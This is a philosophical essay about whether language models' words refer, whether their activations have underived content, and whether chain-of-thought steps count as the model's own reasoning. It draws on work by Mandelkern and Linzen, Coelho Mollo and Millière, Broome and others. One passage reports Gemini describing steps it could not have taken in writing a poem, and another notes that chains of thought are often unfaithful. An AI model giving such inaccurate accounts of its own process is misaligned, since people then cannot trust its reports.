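A model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that its word "apple" might still refer to apples, because people also refer to things they have had almost no contact with.

In one thought experiment, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks aren't about anyone. A student called Luke then texts the same sentence, having just read it in a very short article that taught him all he knows about Peano. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got the name from people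 whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A model could learn from the same article and write the same sentence. Unlike the tracks in the sand, the words in the article have a history of people using them to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave this open, but point out that models use language in ordinary ways and so look more like Luke than like the ants.

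Luke presumably intends "Peano" to refer to the same person it refers to in the article. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke's theory of names, which requires such an intention, and it isn't clear that a model can have one. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Steffen Koch argues that the model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers built it to continue the patterns in its training text. Jessica Pepp argues that names can keep their reference through mechanical repetition, without any intention.

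Either reply would allow the model's words to refer. However, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that a causal history alone is not enough, because it doesn't explain how reference guides what the model does. If "1410" in a chain of thought stands for a number only because of how people have used the numeral, the fact that it stands for that number could play no role in how the model gets 1692.

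### Like the books in a library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison into a view they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and its text has only *derivative* meaning, which comes from what people wrote. Similarly, a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even if the copy was made by accident.

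Unlike a copier, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald explain how a new sentence could also have derivative meaning. Suppose a program picks words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They think each word keeps its meaning but the sentence as a whole has none, because the word order is an accident. A second program replaces the name in a human sentence and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. They argue that a language model reliably keeps a more general feature of its training text, which is that the text makes sense.

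A new line of working could therefore be meaningful even if the model had no thoughts. But one might doubt that the model produces words. Mandelkern and Linzen note that in one sense of "word", a string counts only if it is a meaningful item of a language, and a string that looks like a word might not be one. Another reason for doubt is that a model may split "1410" into the tokens "14" and "10", and each token enters the next forward pass as a vector.

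This doesn't seem like a good reason to deny that the output is in a public language. People spell words with letters that mean nothing by themselves, and Luke's phone sends his message as a series of numbers. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about a program trained on single letters. They think that if it reliably produced real words, those words could inherit their meaning even though the program worked with letters. The objection is more useful as a warning about how the model uses its own output, since the next pass can use a token whether or not it is an English word.

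A library full of books about Peano has no thoughts about him. If the words in a chain of thought had only inherited meaning, they would have meaning but not for the model, as premise (1) of the argument from borrowed meaning implies. We have to look at the activations to find out whether inheritance is the only source of their meaning.

### Training as a source of content

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world without depending on human interpretation. They call this connection to the world *referential grounding*. Linking a word to an image, to other words or to a database only connects one representation with another, which leaves open what the second is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that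 the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Dretske and Millikan, explain content by information and function. They hold that training can select a state because of the information it carries. Training text carries information about the world because people living in the world wrote it. This connection is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books.

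The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model first learns to predict the next token, so its states might have only the job of tracking patterns in text. The main argument of Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore relies on a later stage, in which companies train the model to give answers that people rate as helpful, harmless and accurate. In outline:

1. This training favours true answers, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
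2. Whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on patterns in text.
3. So the training favours some internal states because they carry information about the world.
4. A state with that history has the function of representing the world, and it can fail to do so correctly.
5. So some of the model's states have content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

Step (1) faces a problem, because people reward answers they believe or like, whether or not they are true. If they wrongly thought that Sydney was the capital, the training would favour "Sydney". But the argument works if people are right often enough for the truth of the answers to explain why a state survived, just as bees' dances need only lead to nectar often enough. This is less of a problem for sums, since a program can check the answers.

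Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this later training also seem to write meaningful text. That is a good reason not to claim that the meaning of all a model's words depends on the training. It counts less against the claim about activations, because the words could have inherited their meaning anyway.

Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise the paper's argument in a later post. Two readers reply that people still supply all the meaning, because people write the text, set the targets and judge the results. One of these readers, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how the model differs from a simple controller, such as an oven thermostat, which engineers also adjust until it works.

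In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that Dretske's theory allows for "synthetic, original intentionality" in a system that learns, because the engineers who train a model don't decide which activation will represent what. They choose only what counts as success, whereas an engineer who builds a thermostat chooses a metal strip to stand for the temperature. This difference matters if content is derived only when someone has assigned it. A controller that learned which of its states to use might also have a little underived content, but that seems tolerable.

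### What Othello-GPT shows

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet five conditions taken from different theories of representation. They say the models' activations carry information about the world, affect what the models write, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. They also say that training has selected the activations for what they do.

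Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. The network learned only from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any rules or pictures of the board, and became good at predicting legal moves. The researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of its training, and it did equally well on games that began with that move.

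To find out how, the researchers trained *probes*, which are separate programs that predict something from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty from the activations partway through a game, and they were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The activations might just store the list of moves, and a probe might have learned enough of the rules to compute the board from the moves.

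The researchers therefore changed the activations so that the probe's output for a particular square changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. So the network was using the information the probe detected to predict moves.

This is strong evidence of an internal state that functions as a board. It is harder to say what the state represents. Grzankowski reports that Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Experiments can narrow down the content in this way, as they have with toads and flies. But the network has never encountered a physical board, so Grzankowski suggests that it may represent an abstract one. A sceptic could say that it represents only which moves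 tend to follow which.

Probes and interventions also can't show by themselves that a state can be wrong. As Millière and Buckner explain, that requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do. Once we have such a theory, experiments can help explain mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether its activations encode the subject as plural, and whether correcting them corrects the verb. If both are true, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

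In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models have beliefs and desires, but they don't think these methods can prove it. They imagine discovering that whenever a person thinks about Aristotle, some of her neurons light up in the shape of Argentina. Nobody would conclude that she was thinking about Argentina. The comparison is a little unfair to the Othello research, where changing the pattern had just the effects we would expect if it stood for the board. But Cappelen and Dever are right that the word "represents" adds a philosophical claim to the experimental result.

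Other research suggests that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a model's representations may be extremely complex and depend heavily on context. Such rules could still use information about the board, but the network would then be less like a player who understands the game.

A game with fixed rules is also a favourable case. A study by Nanda and other colleagues is closer to the multiplication example. They trained a small network to add numbers as people add hours on a clock, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method, placing the numbers round a circle and adding them by moving along it. The circle mirrors this kind of addition, but it also mirrors other things, such as compass directions. Goldstein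 and Levinstein say that similar structure can't by itself determine what a state is about. Training might, because it rewarded the network for correct sums.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires is that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. This is weaker evidence against the claim that activations have content, since a frog's brain state can represent a fly even if the frog has no stable opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that models understand anything or have minds. So even if they are right, underived content wouldn't be enough to show that a model thinks.

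### The charge of derived intentionality

Cappelen and Dever also answer the objection that any content a model has must come from us. They imagine a woman called Alex who silently thinks "Quarks come in three colors". She became able to think about quarks by learning that part of English, so the content of her thought seems to come from the language. Even her perceptual beliefs get their content partly from evolution, which shaped her senses to represent certain things. Cappelen and Dever argue that if an origin outside the thinker makes content derived, then Alex's content is derived too and she still has beliefs, and if it doesn't, then a model's training doesn't make its content derived either.

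This argument works against anyone who objects only to the history of a model's states, because hardly any human thought would pass that test. But it doesn't show that the activations have content. A critic can say that Alex's thought about quarks builds on perceptions and other thoughts that already had content, while nothing in the model has any. Cappelen and Dever's main reason for attributing thoughts to models is that we can observe them understanding and answering questions. Someone who doubts that we observe this will still need an argument like Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

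### Consequences for a chain of thought

Whether a chain of thought can be part of a cognitive process depends on what the activations are like, and on whether a cognitive process needs underived content in every part that has content or only in some part. If the words themselves have only derived content, there are four possibilities:

| | Activations have underived content | Activations lack it |
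|---|---|---|
| **Some part must have it** | The process can be cognitive and the words can be part of it | The model's process isn't cognitive |
| **Every part with content must have it** | Activations can be part of a cognitive process, but the words can't | The words can't be part of a cognitive process |

In the top left case, a forward pass could supply the underived content, as the brain does for a person with a pencil, and the written "1410" could carry a result to the next pass. The activations that supply the content would have to be the ones involved in the calculation, because a model that represents Canberra correctly might still multiply without representing any numbers.

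Showing that a model's activations have content isn't enough to show that its words meet the stricter demand, which excludes borrowed content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's outputs would get their meaning from its internal states and so wouldn't depend on human interpreters. But the outputs would then borrow their content from the model instead of from us.

If the activations have no underived content, the model is like a calculator running in an empty room. Its written steps can still be part of the computation, but the model's process isn't thinking on either demand. A process with no content at all would technically satisfy the stricter demand, but nobody who makes that demand would call it cognitive. A person could still use the steps in her own thinking. If she reads the model's 1410 and adds 282 to it, the numeral has the same role as one a friend wrote for her.

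### Giving a word a new use

A model might be able to give a word content of its own, contrary to the table's premise that a model's words have only derived content. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about them under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it couldn't have inherited that reference from the training text.

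Lederman and Mahowald argue against the idea that the user supplied the reference by asking for a name, since the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same request. They think the library view's best option is that readers supply the reference when they work out who fits the description. But that makes it hard to explain why the ants' tracks don't mean anything, since people can read those too. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behaviour, the simplicity of this explanation would be evidence that the model had that intention.

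However, the new name may get its meaning from the ordinary English around it, by standing for whoever did the things the model describes. Cappelen and Dever point out that a model can also choose its own meaning for an existing word when asked. A chain of thought could begin by letting "blip" stand for 47 × 30. This meaning would be new, but it would still be derived, because the model would have assigned it using public symbols.

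A word could also acquire a use without anyone defining it. Suppose training rewards a model only for the correct final order of the five cups, and the model gradually comes to write "rain in Lyon" for one order and "fog in Lyon" for another. Training has preserved these phrases because they carry information about the cups from one pass to the next.

Millikan explains the bee's dance the same way, with the dancer in place of the earlier pass and the bees that follow in place of the later one. If her theory applies here, "rain in Lyon" has underived content about the cups, and is false if they are in a different order. The phrase gets this content from its role between passes rather than from the activations that produced it, so it could satisfy even the stricter requirement. To show that a real model had done this, researchers would have to swap the phrases and get the corresponding change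 in the final order. They would also need evidence that training had strengthened this use because it worked.

An ordinary numeral could acquire content in the same way. If training rewards a model for correct sums, and writing "1410" helps because later passes use it as the product, then the numeral has that function in the model as well as its meaning in public notation. Usually the two contents would match, so nobody would notice the second. They would differ if training led a model to write every intermediate product one too high and correct for this when adding. The model would write "1411" for 47 × 30, which is wrong in public notation, but it would still reach 1692 because "1411" stands for 1410 in the model's own use.

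## When written or spoken steps are the agent's own reasoning

A pupil copies "47 × 30 = 1410" from a classmate and adds 282 to get her answer. Even if the written 1410 is part of her calculation, she didn't reason her way to it. So a step can be part of the process that produces a person's answer without being that person's own reasoning.

We use this distinction to locate mistakes. If the classmate had written 1470, the pupil would have got 1752 by adding correctly, and her only mistake would have been to trust the classmate. If she had got 1470 by multiplying badly, the mistake would have been in her own reasoning. To tell which steps are hers, we need to know what it takes to *infer* a conclusion from premises rather than just end up with it.

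### The taking condition

Someone remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. One belief has caused another, but that can happen without reasoning. For example, a man who once got terrible news on a rainy day might believe that more bad news is coming whenever he notices rain, though he sees no connection between the two.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian separates such cases with what he calls the *taking condition*. A person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws the conclusion for that reason. On this view, taking premises to support a conclusion is something she does, so we can hold her responsible for doing it badly.

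It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like one more premise. The reasoner would then have to take the enlarged set to support the conclusion, which would add another premise, and so on without end. The condition also seems too demanding for quick inferences. Boghossian himself notes that the conclusion about the streets comes automatically, apparently without any taking, though an adult could stop and ask whether the premise supports it.

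Wright (2012) thinks philosophers should drop the taking condition, and argues for this by comparing inference with rational action. Someone can open a window because the room is stuffy without also judging that stuffiness is a reason to open windows. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, agrees that we can understand inference without the condition, and argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we get by inferring.

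A weaker idea survives these objections. It would be very strange to say, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". He thinks any theory of inference should explain it. The oddity also gives a rough test of whether a step is the agent's own reasoning. The pupil can say "47 × 30 is 1410, but I've no idea how you'd get that" without sounding strange, because she only copied that line, but it would be strange for her to say the same about the addition she did herself.

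### Sentences said to oneself

John Broome's account of reasoning fits inner speech well. In one of his examples, a person tells herself that platypuses lay eggs, that if they lay eggs they aren't mammals, and therefore that they aren't mammals. Platypuses are mammals, but people can reason from a false premise. Broome calls reasoning *explicit* when the reasoner says such sentences to herself, usually silently but sometimes aloud. He doesn't claim that all conscious reasoning is explicit.

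Broome holds that reasoning is an operation on the contents of a person's attitudes, such as what she believes about platypuses. She follows a rule that leads from those contents to a new one, and comes to believe it. He thinks following a rule consists in having a complex disposition, and he wants the account to explain how reasoning can be something a person does. He also gives a role to a *linking belief*, roughly that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he doesn't want this belief merely to cause her to believe the conclusion.

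An actor could recite the same three sentences on stage, including the "so", without inferring anything. The sentences are the person's reasoning only if she gets from one to the next by following the rule, so we shouldn't rely on words like "so" and "therefore" as evidence of reasoning, in a play or in a model's output. This condition leaves open whether the sentences carry the contents she operates on or merely express them, because the operation is the same in either case.

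### Inference without reflection

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, aim to describe inference as psychologists might study it, without assuming that it is conscious or deliberate. In one of their examples, someone is so absorbed in a book that she doesn't consciously notice her front door opening. She usually hears the landlord at the door, but she knows he is abroad. When she looks up, she believes that her roommate is home. Habit alone would have made her think of the landlord, so she probably inferred that her roommate was home.

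They call the basic kind of inference a *bare inferential transition*. It has three conditions:

1. Both mental states are built from parts, as a sentence is and a picture isn't.
2. The system has a built-in rule that applies to the states because of their structure.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the move from one state to the other.

The rule has to be formal, such as inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p", whatever p and q are about. In an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people saw an "if p then q" sentence for 2.5 seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they weren't aware of it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q didn't do the same for p, although both had appeared in the sentence. So people seem to have applied the rule without noticing its second premise.

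Inference also responds to evidence. If you learned that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. An association between two thoughts doesn't go away just because you discover that it makes no sense.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a *rich* transition, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse. This comes closer to the taking condition but doesn't require a separate belief about the premises each time.

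### Copied, inserted and late steps

We can compare these accounts by varying where a line of working comes from:

| Line of working | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written and followed | She works out 1410, writes it down and adds 282 to it | It writes 1410, and later passes use it in the sum |
| Copied | She copies 1410 from a classmate | It repeats 1410 from a solution in its prompt |
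| Inserted | Someone changes her 1410 to 1470 while she is out of the room | A researcher changes 1410 to 1470 before the model continues |
| Written too late | She remembers that the answer is 1692, then writes out the working | It settles on 1692 within its layers, then writes out the working |

In the first case, the person's steps are her reasoning on all three accounts. The model's steps have at least the right causal order, but whether it infers one from another depends on how its passes work.

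The copied line shows that inference lies in the moves between lines, not in the lines themselves. The classmate can reach 1410 as a conclusion, and the pupil can then use it as a premise. She may have inferred that it was correct from her classmate's skill at sums, but that is reasoning about the classmate. If she later multiplies 47 by 30 herself, she has her own grounds for the line, even though what is written stays the same.

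We can't always tell from a model's output whether it copied a line from the prompt. A researcher could test this by putting a wrong product in the prompt and seeing whether the model repeats it. Even if the prompt doesn't contain the product, the model might recall it from training rather than infer it.

When someone alters the page, the person may notice the handwriting or remember that she got 1410. If she doesn't, her addition is still her own reasoning, but it starts from a premise somebody else planted.

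A model has less evidence about whether a line is its own. Its later activations depend only on the text and the weights, so they need not reflect who wrote the line. If a researcher inserts exactly what the model would have written, everything that follows is the same as if the model had written it. An insertion that the model would have been unlikely to write might be detectable, because the model's activations could reflect the line's improbability.

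A model may still have steps of its own. A person who finds an old page of her own working may have forgotten doing it, and she would use a skilful forgery in the same way, but she still did the working on the genuine page.

Random choice produces a stranger case, because the program can pick 1470 even when the network gave 1410 a higher probability. Nobody else inserted the number, but the error is more like a slip of the pen than a bad inference.

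Working that the person does after reaching her answer satisfies only half of the taking condition. She takes it to support 1692, but she doesn't believe the answer because of it. She may still infer each line from the one before. If the working led to 1752 and changed her mind, it would be part of how she reached her new answer.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a model explaining its work after the fact. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. They suggest that a model's report about itself is introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause the report. They think Gemini's report was more likely an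 imitation of what human writers say.

They also mention that the rhymes in the poem's first two lines became part of the model's input and may have led it to rhyme the later lines in the same way. So the opening could have been part of the process of writing the poem, even if the account of the "creative process" was not.

### An argument that language models don't think

If language models don't think, their written steps can't be their own reasoning, however useful the steps are. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue for this as follows:

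1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

They call a system rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that its premises entail or support its conclusions. This allows for ordinary human errors and biases. They accept (1) because they think that if a system never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it wasn't a thinker than that it was an utterly irrational one.

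Their reason for (2) is that a model's evidence would be about words. The fact that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is" does not imply anything about which city is the capital. Drawing conclusions about Australia from such evidence would mean confusing words with the things they stand for.

This assumes that training on text can only produce states about text. If training can give activations content about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, a model might also have premises about Australia. Stoljar and Zhang consider the possibility that a model's conclusions are about words too, in which case it might be inferring correctly. They would then be left with the weaker conclusion that models don't think about the world.

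In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) attack (1) instead. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Since inferring is a kind of thinking, a system that infers badly is still thinking. They argue that this is true on the taking account, on the account of bare transitions, and on Cameron Buckner's view that some inferences are judgements of similarity.

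This shows that irrational inference would be enough for thinking. It is less effective against the reason for (1), which is about when we should attribute inferences at all. We count the pupil's faulty step as an inference partly because so many of her other steps make sense. If none did, we might doubt that she was doing sums. But language models clearly aren't in that position, because many of their written steps support the next ones. The dispute is about whether the models make those inferences or just produce text in which a reader can find them.

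### Association and fixed weights

Gottlieb and colleagues don't think that models infer either. Their own view is that if language models think, they probably only *associate*, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They separate association from inference by asking how one could change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. The reason doesn't help, but there are two things that might:

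- **Extinction** presents one thing repeatedly without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food comes.
- **Counterconditioning** attaches the opposite value to something, for instance by punishing what was previously rewarding.

If only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a mental transition, and giving reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this is true of language models. They treat further training on text as extinction. A model that had learned only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" after training on enough other text. They treat training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because low scores discourage answers like "that's a stupid question". Changing how randomly the program picks tokens doesn't directly change any particular transition.

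That leaves prompts. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that this looks like learning and doesn't look much like association. But they deny that a prompt can change a model's thinking by giving it reasons:

1. A reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it.
2. Any beliefs a language model has are in its weights.
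3. A prompt doesn't change the weights.
4. So a prompt can't give a model a reason that moves it.

For example, a user might tell a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas. This is a good reason not to call Baltimore the capital of Texas, but on their view it can't be the model's reason.

If the argument worked, it would also apply to steps that a model writes for itself. Writing "47 × 30 = 1410" doesn't change the model's weights either, so the argument would imply that the model can't believe that line or use it as a reason for the next one.

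The argument is weakest in (1) and (2), which treat all believing as standing belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places a neural network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements, such as the thought that France has won more medals than Australia, in its activations. Gottlieb and colleagues cite him for the claim about weights, but the claim about activations is the relevant one here, because prompts and written steps change activations, and Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts.

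Human reasoning often relies on thoughts that aren't standing beliefs. The person multiplying 47 by 36 may forget the 1410 a minute later, but it was still her reason for writing 1692. She can also reason from something she doesn't believe, as in Chalmers's example of supposing that it is raining in order to conclude that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled.

Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a model never accepts or even supposes anything, and that its activations are nothing like a judgement. But that would be a different objection, which wouldn't depend on whether the weights are fixed.

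The test with bananas gives a similar result. If someone tells a model that all the bananas in a story are red, the model can start calling them red without thousands of new examples. If they delete that sentence, the model will go back to calling them yellow. Its general tendency to call bananas yellow hasn't changed, but its current steps responded to the information. This is some evidence that the steps aren't just fixed associations between words.

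It isn't yet evidence of a bare inferential transition, which must depend on the structure of the model's states. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies suggesting that transformers don't bind variables, which roughly means assigning particular items to general roles such as "the one who lives there". Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues suggesting that they do. When a model read that Greg lives in Italy, its activations for "Greg" and "Italy" shared a pattern that marked them as belonging together. The researchers could use this pattern to work out which person the model connected with which country. That is some of the structure an inference would need, but it doesn't show that a formal rule produces the model's next step.

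### Which system does the reasoning

A "language model" could be the underlying network or one of the many instances of it running at a given time. Gottlieb and colleagues mention this distinction and hope it doesn't matter, but it does matter for deciding whose reasoning the steps are. The same network can write 1692 in one conversation and, after a researcher has inserted 1470, write 1752 in another. If the network were the reasoner, it would have reached both conclusions, and the steps in each conversation would be unrelated to one of them. It makes more sense to attribute the steps to the network together with the text of one conversation.

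Counting the text as part of the system also weakens the argument from fixed weights, because the text changes with every token. A written line might even serve as a standing belief, as Otto's notebook entry is supposed to. But someone who rejects the extended mind will call the text an input, so this reply is less secure than the one about passing judgements.

Chalmers says that chain-of-thought models do something at least analogous to "thinking out loud", and he seems to mean the network together with its text. A person's spoken steps can feed back into her reasoning, and so can a model's written ones. He adds that some models use intermediate steps without showing them, which is closer to inner speech. He also warns that the steps are often unfaithful and incomplete. If someone generates a chain of thought for a system that doesn't use one, the text has no role in the system.

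In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that a language model is better seen as one component of a larger agent, with the job that inner speech has in people. On its own, he says, a pure language model lacks lasting memories of its past, stable goals and a consistent point of view. If a user insults it, it may reply angrily, but if someone deletes the insult, no trace of the quarrel remains. He has models such as GPT-3 in mind, and allows that the description may not fit newer ones.

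One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. A person asks it to put coloured blocks in bowls of a different colour. One module describes the scene in English, a language model proposes a step such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, and another module reports whether the step succeeded. All three write in the same prompt. The other modules' lines are insertions from the language model's position, but for the robot as a whole they are part of its own inner speech, much as a person might silently say "got it" when she feels she has hold of a cup.

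Whether another party inserted a step therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent. In a simulation that Buckner describes, researchers at Stanford put 25 agents in a virtual town and gave each a private "inner voice". Human users could write in that voice to give an agent new goals or information. The users clearly weren't parts of the agents, so an agent's private text isn't always its own thinking.

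For steps to be an agent's own reasoning, something may also have to check them. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of the problems unaided, but 74 per cent as part of a system that generated several partial solutions and evaluated them before continuing. This evaluation is a little like regarding a step as support for a conclusion, since it determines which steps the system builds on. Buckner leaves open whether artificial inner speech can count as steps in reasoning without additional modules such as an evaluator.

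This view is hard to reconcile with a reasoning model that writes out a proof, then finds and corrects a mistake in it without any other module. If the same network writes and checks the proof, much as people check their own sums, it isn't clear why the two jobs should need separate components.

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) puts stored files inside the boundary too, applying the parity principle to an agent that looks things up in an indexed store of pages. In one experiment, a small model had to find one of 500 random codes. It succeeded 94 per cent of the time with a correct index and 58 per cent when the index sent it to the wrong pages. So the model was relying on the index, just as the person with the smudged page relied on the numeral.

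When the pages contained encyclopedia facts that the model already knew something about, the agent often answered from its training instead of consulting its store. With 200 facts and a two-level index, the agent never read a page in most attempts, and it answered correctly in only 27 per cent of them all. Mainen concludes that a store extends an agent's cognition only if the agent treats the store as authoritative. That is a reasonable condition for the store to be part of the process, but it isn't enough to make the contents the agent's own reasoning, because the agent also followed the false index.

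Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, interpret the parity principle partly as a limit on delay. Reading from memory in the same program takes about 100 microseconds, while reading from a remote database takes about 110 milliseconds. When they gave agents a fixed time budget for memory, those with the fast store unnecessarily repeated none of 12 actions, while those with the slow store repeated 7.2 on average. They accept Adams and Aizawa's point that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of cognition. They claim only that a fast store can have the same function as what engineers already call working memory.

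Speed also doesn't ensure that an agent uses what it has stored. In another experiment, agents saved up to 17 items but read from the store only once. Khan and Lipizzi therefore recommend writing the program so that it consults the store before every action. This guarantees that the stored lines affect what happens next, but only by making the agent rely on them whether or not the language model would have done so. Under the taking condition, this counts as the agent's own reasoning only if the program is part of the agent and running it amounts to taking the stored lines as reasons. A simple lookup that blocks repeated actions doesn't seem much like taking those lines as reasons.

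### "Reasoning" as a label

Another objection is that the question comes from a misleading name. Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that researchers came to call models reasoners because of the format of their output, not any logical process behind it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* points out that some software now has a "thinking" setting that makes the model write a longer response. It introduces the word *glosslighting* for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its ordinary associations.

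The objection is right that the label isn't evidence of reasoning, since a program could print "thinking" above a list of random numbers. But this doesn't show that the labeled text isn't reasoning, so Højer needs a further argument. He argues that a language model just maps a text to probabilities for the next token, that training makes those probabilities match regularities in data, and that nothing in the design guarantees they will conform to logic.

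Descriptions at two levels can both be true. People infer things, although their brains consist of cells that respond to chemical and electrical signals, and nothing about the cells guarantees logic either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind could have a built-in rule and break it most of the time. So even frequent lapses don't prove that a model has no rules. Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data. This would avoid one ambiguity but create another, since philosophers use "inference" for the thing in dispute.

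He also proposes a measurement that could help. For a logical rule that leads from certain premises to a conclusion, it asks whether

p(conclusion | premises) ≥ 1 − δ

where p is the probability that the model continues with the conclusion, and δ is a small allowance for error. The inequality should still hold when researchers change details that don't affect the logic. They might replace "if the bridge is closed, the tunnel is free" with a sentence about imaginary objects that never appeared in the training text.

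Højer thinks passing the test would show only that the model's probabilities are stable. But for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, an inferential rule applies whatever the premises are about, and such a rule would produce this stability. Passing would therefore be evidence that a model infers in their less demanding sense, especially if researchers could trace the result to structured states inside the model. It wouldn't show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion.
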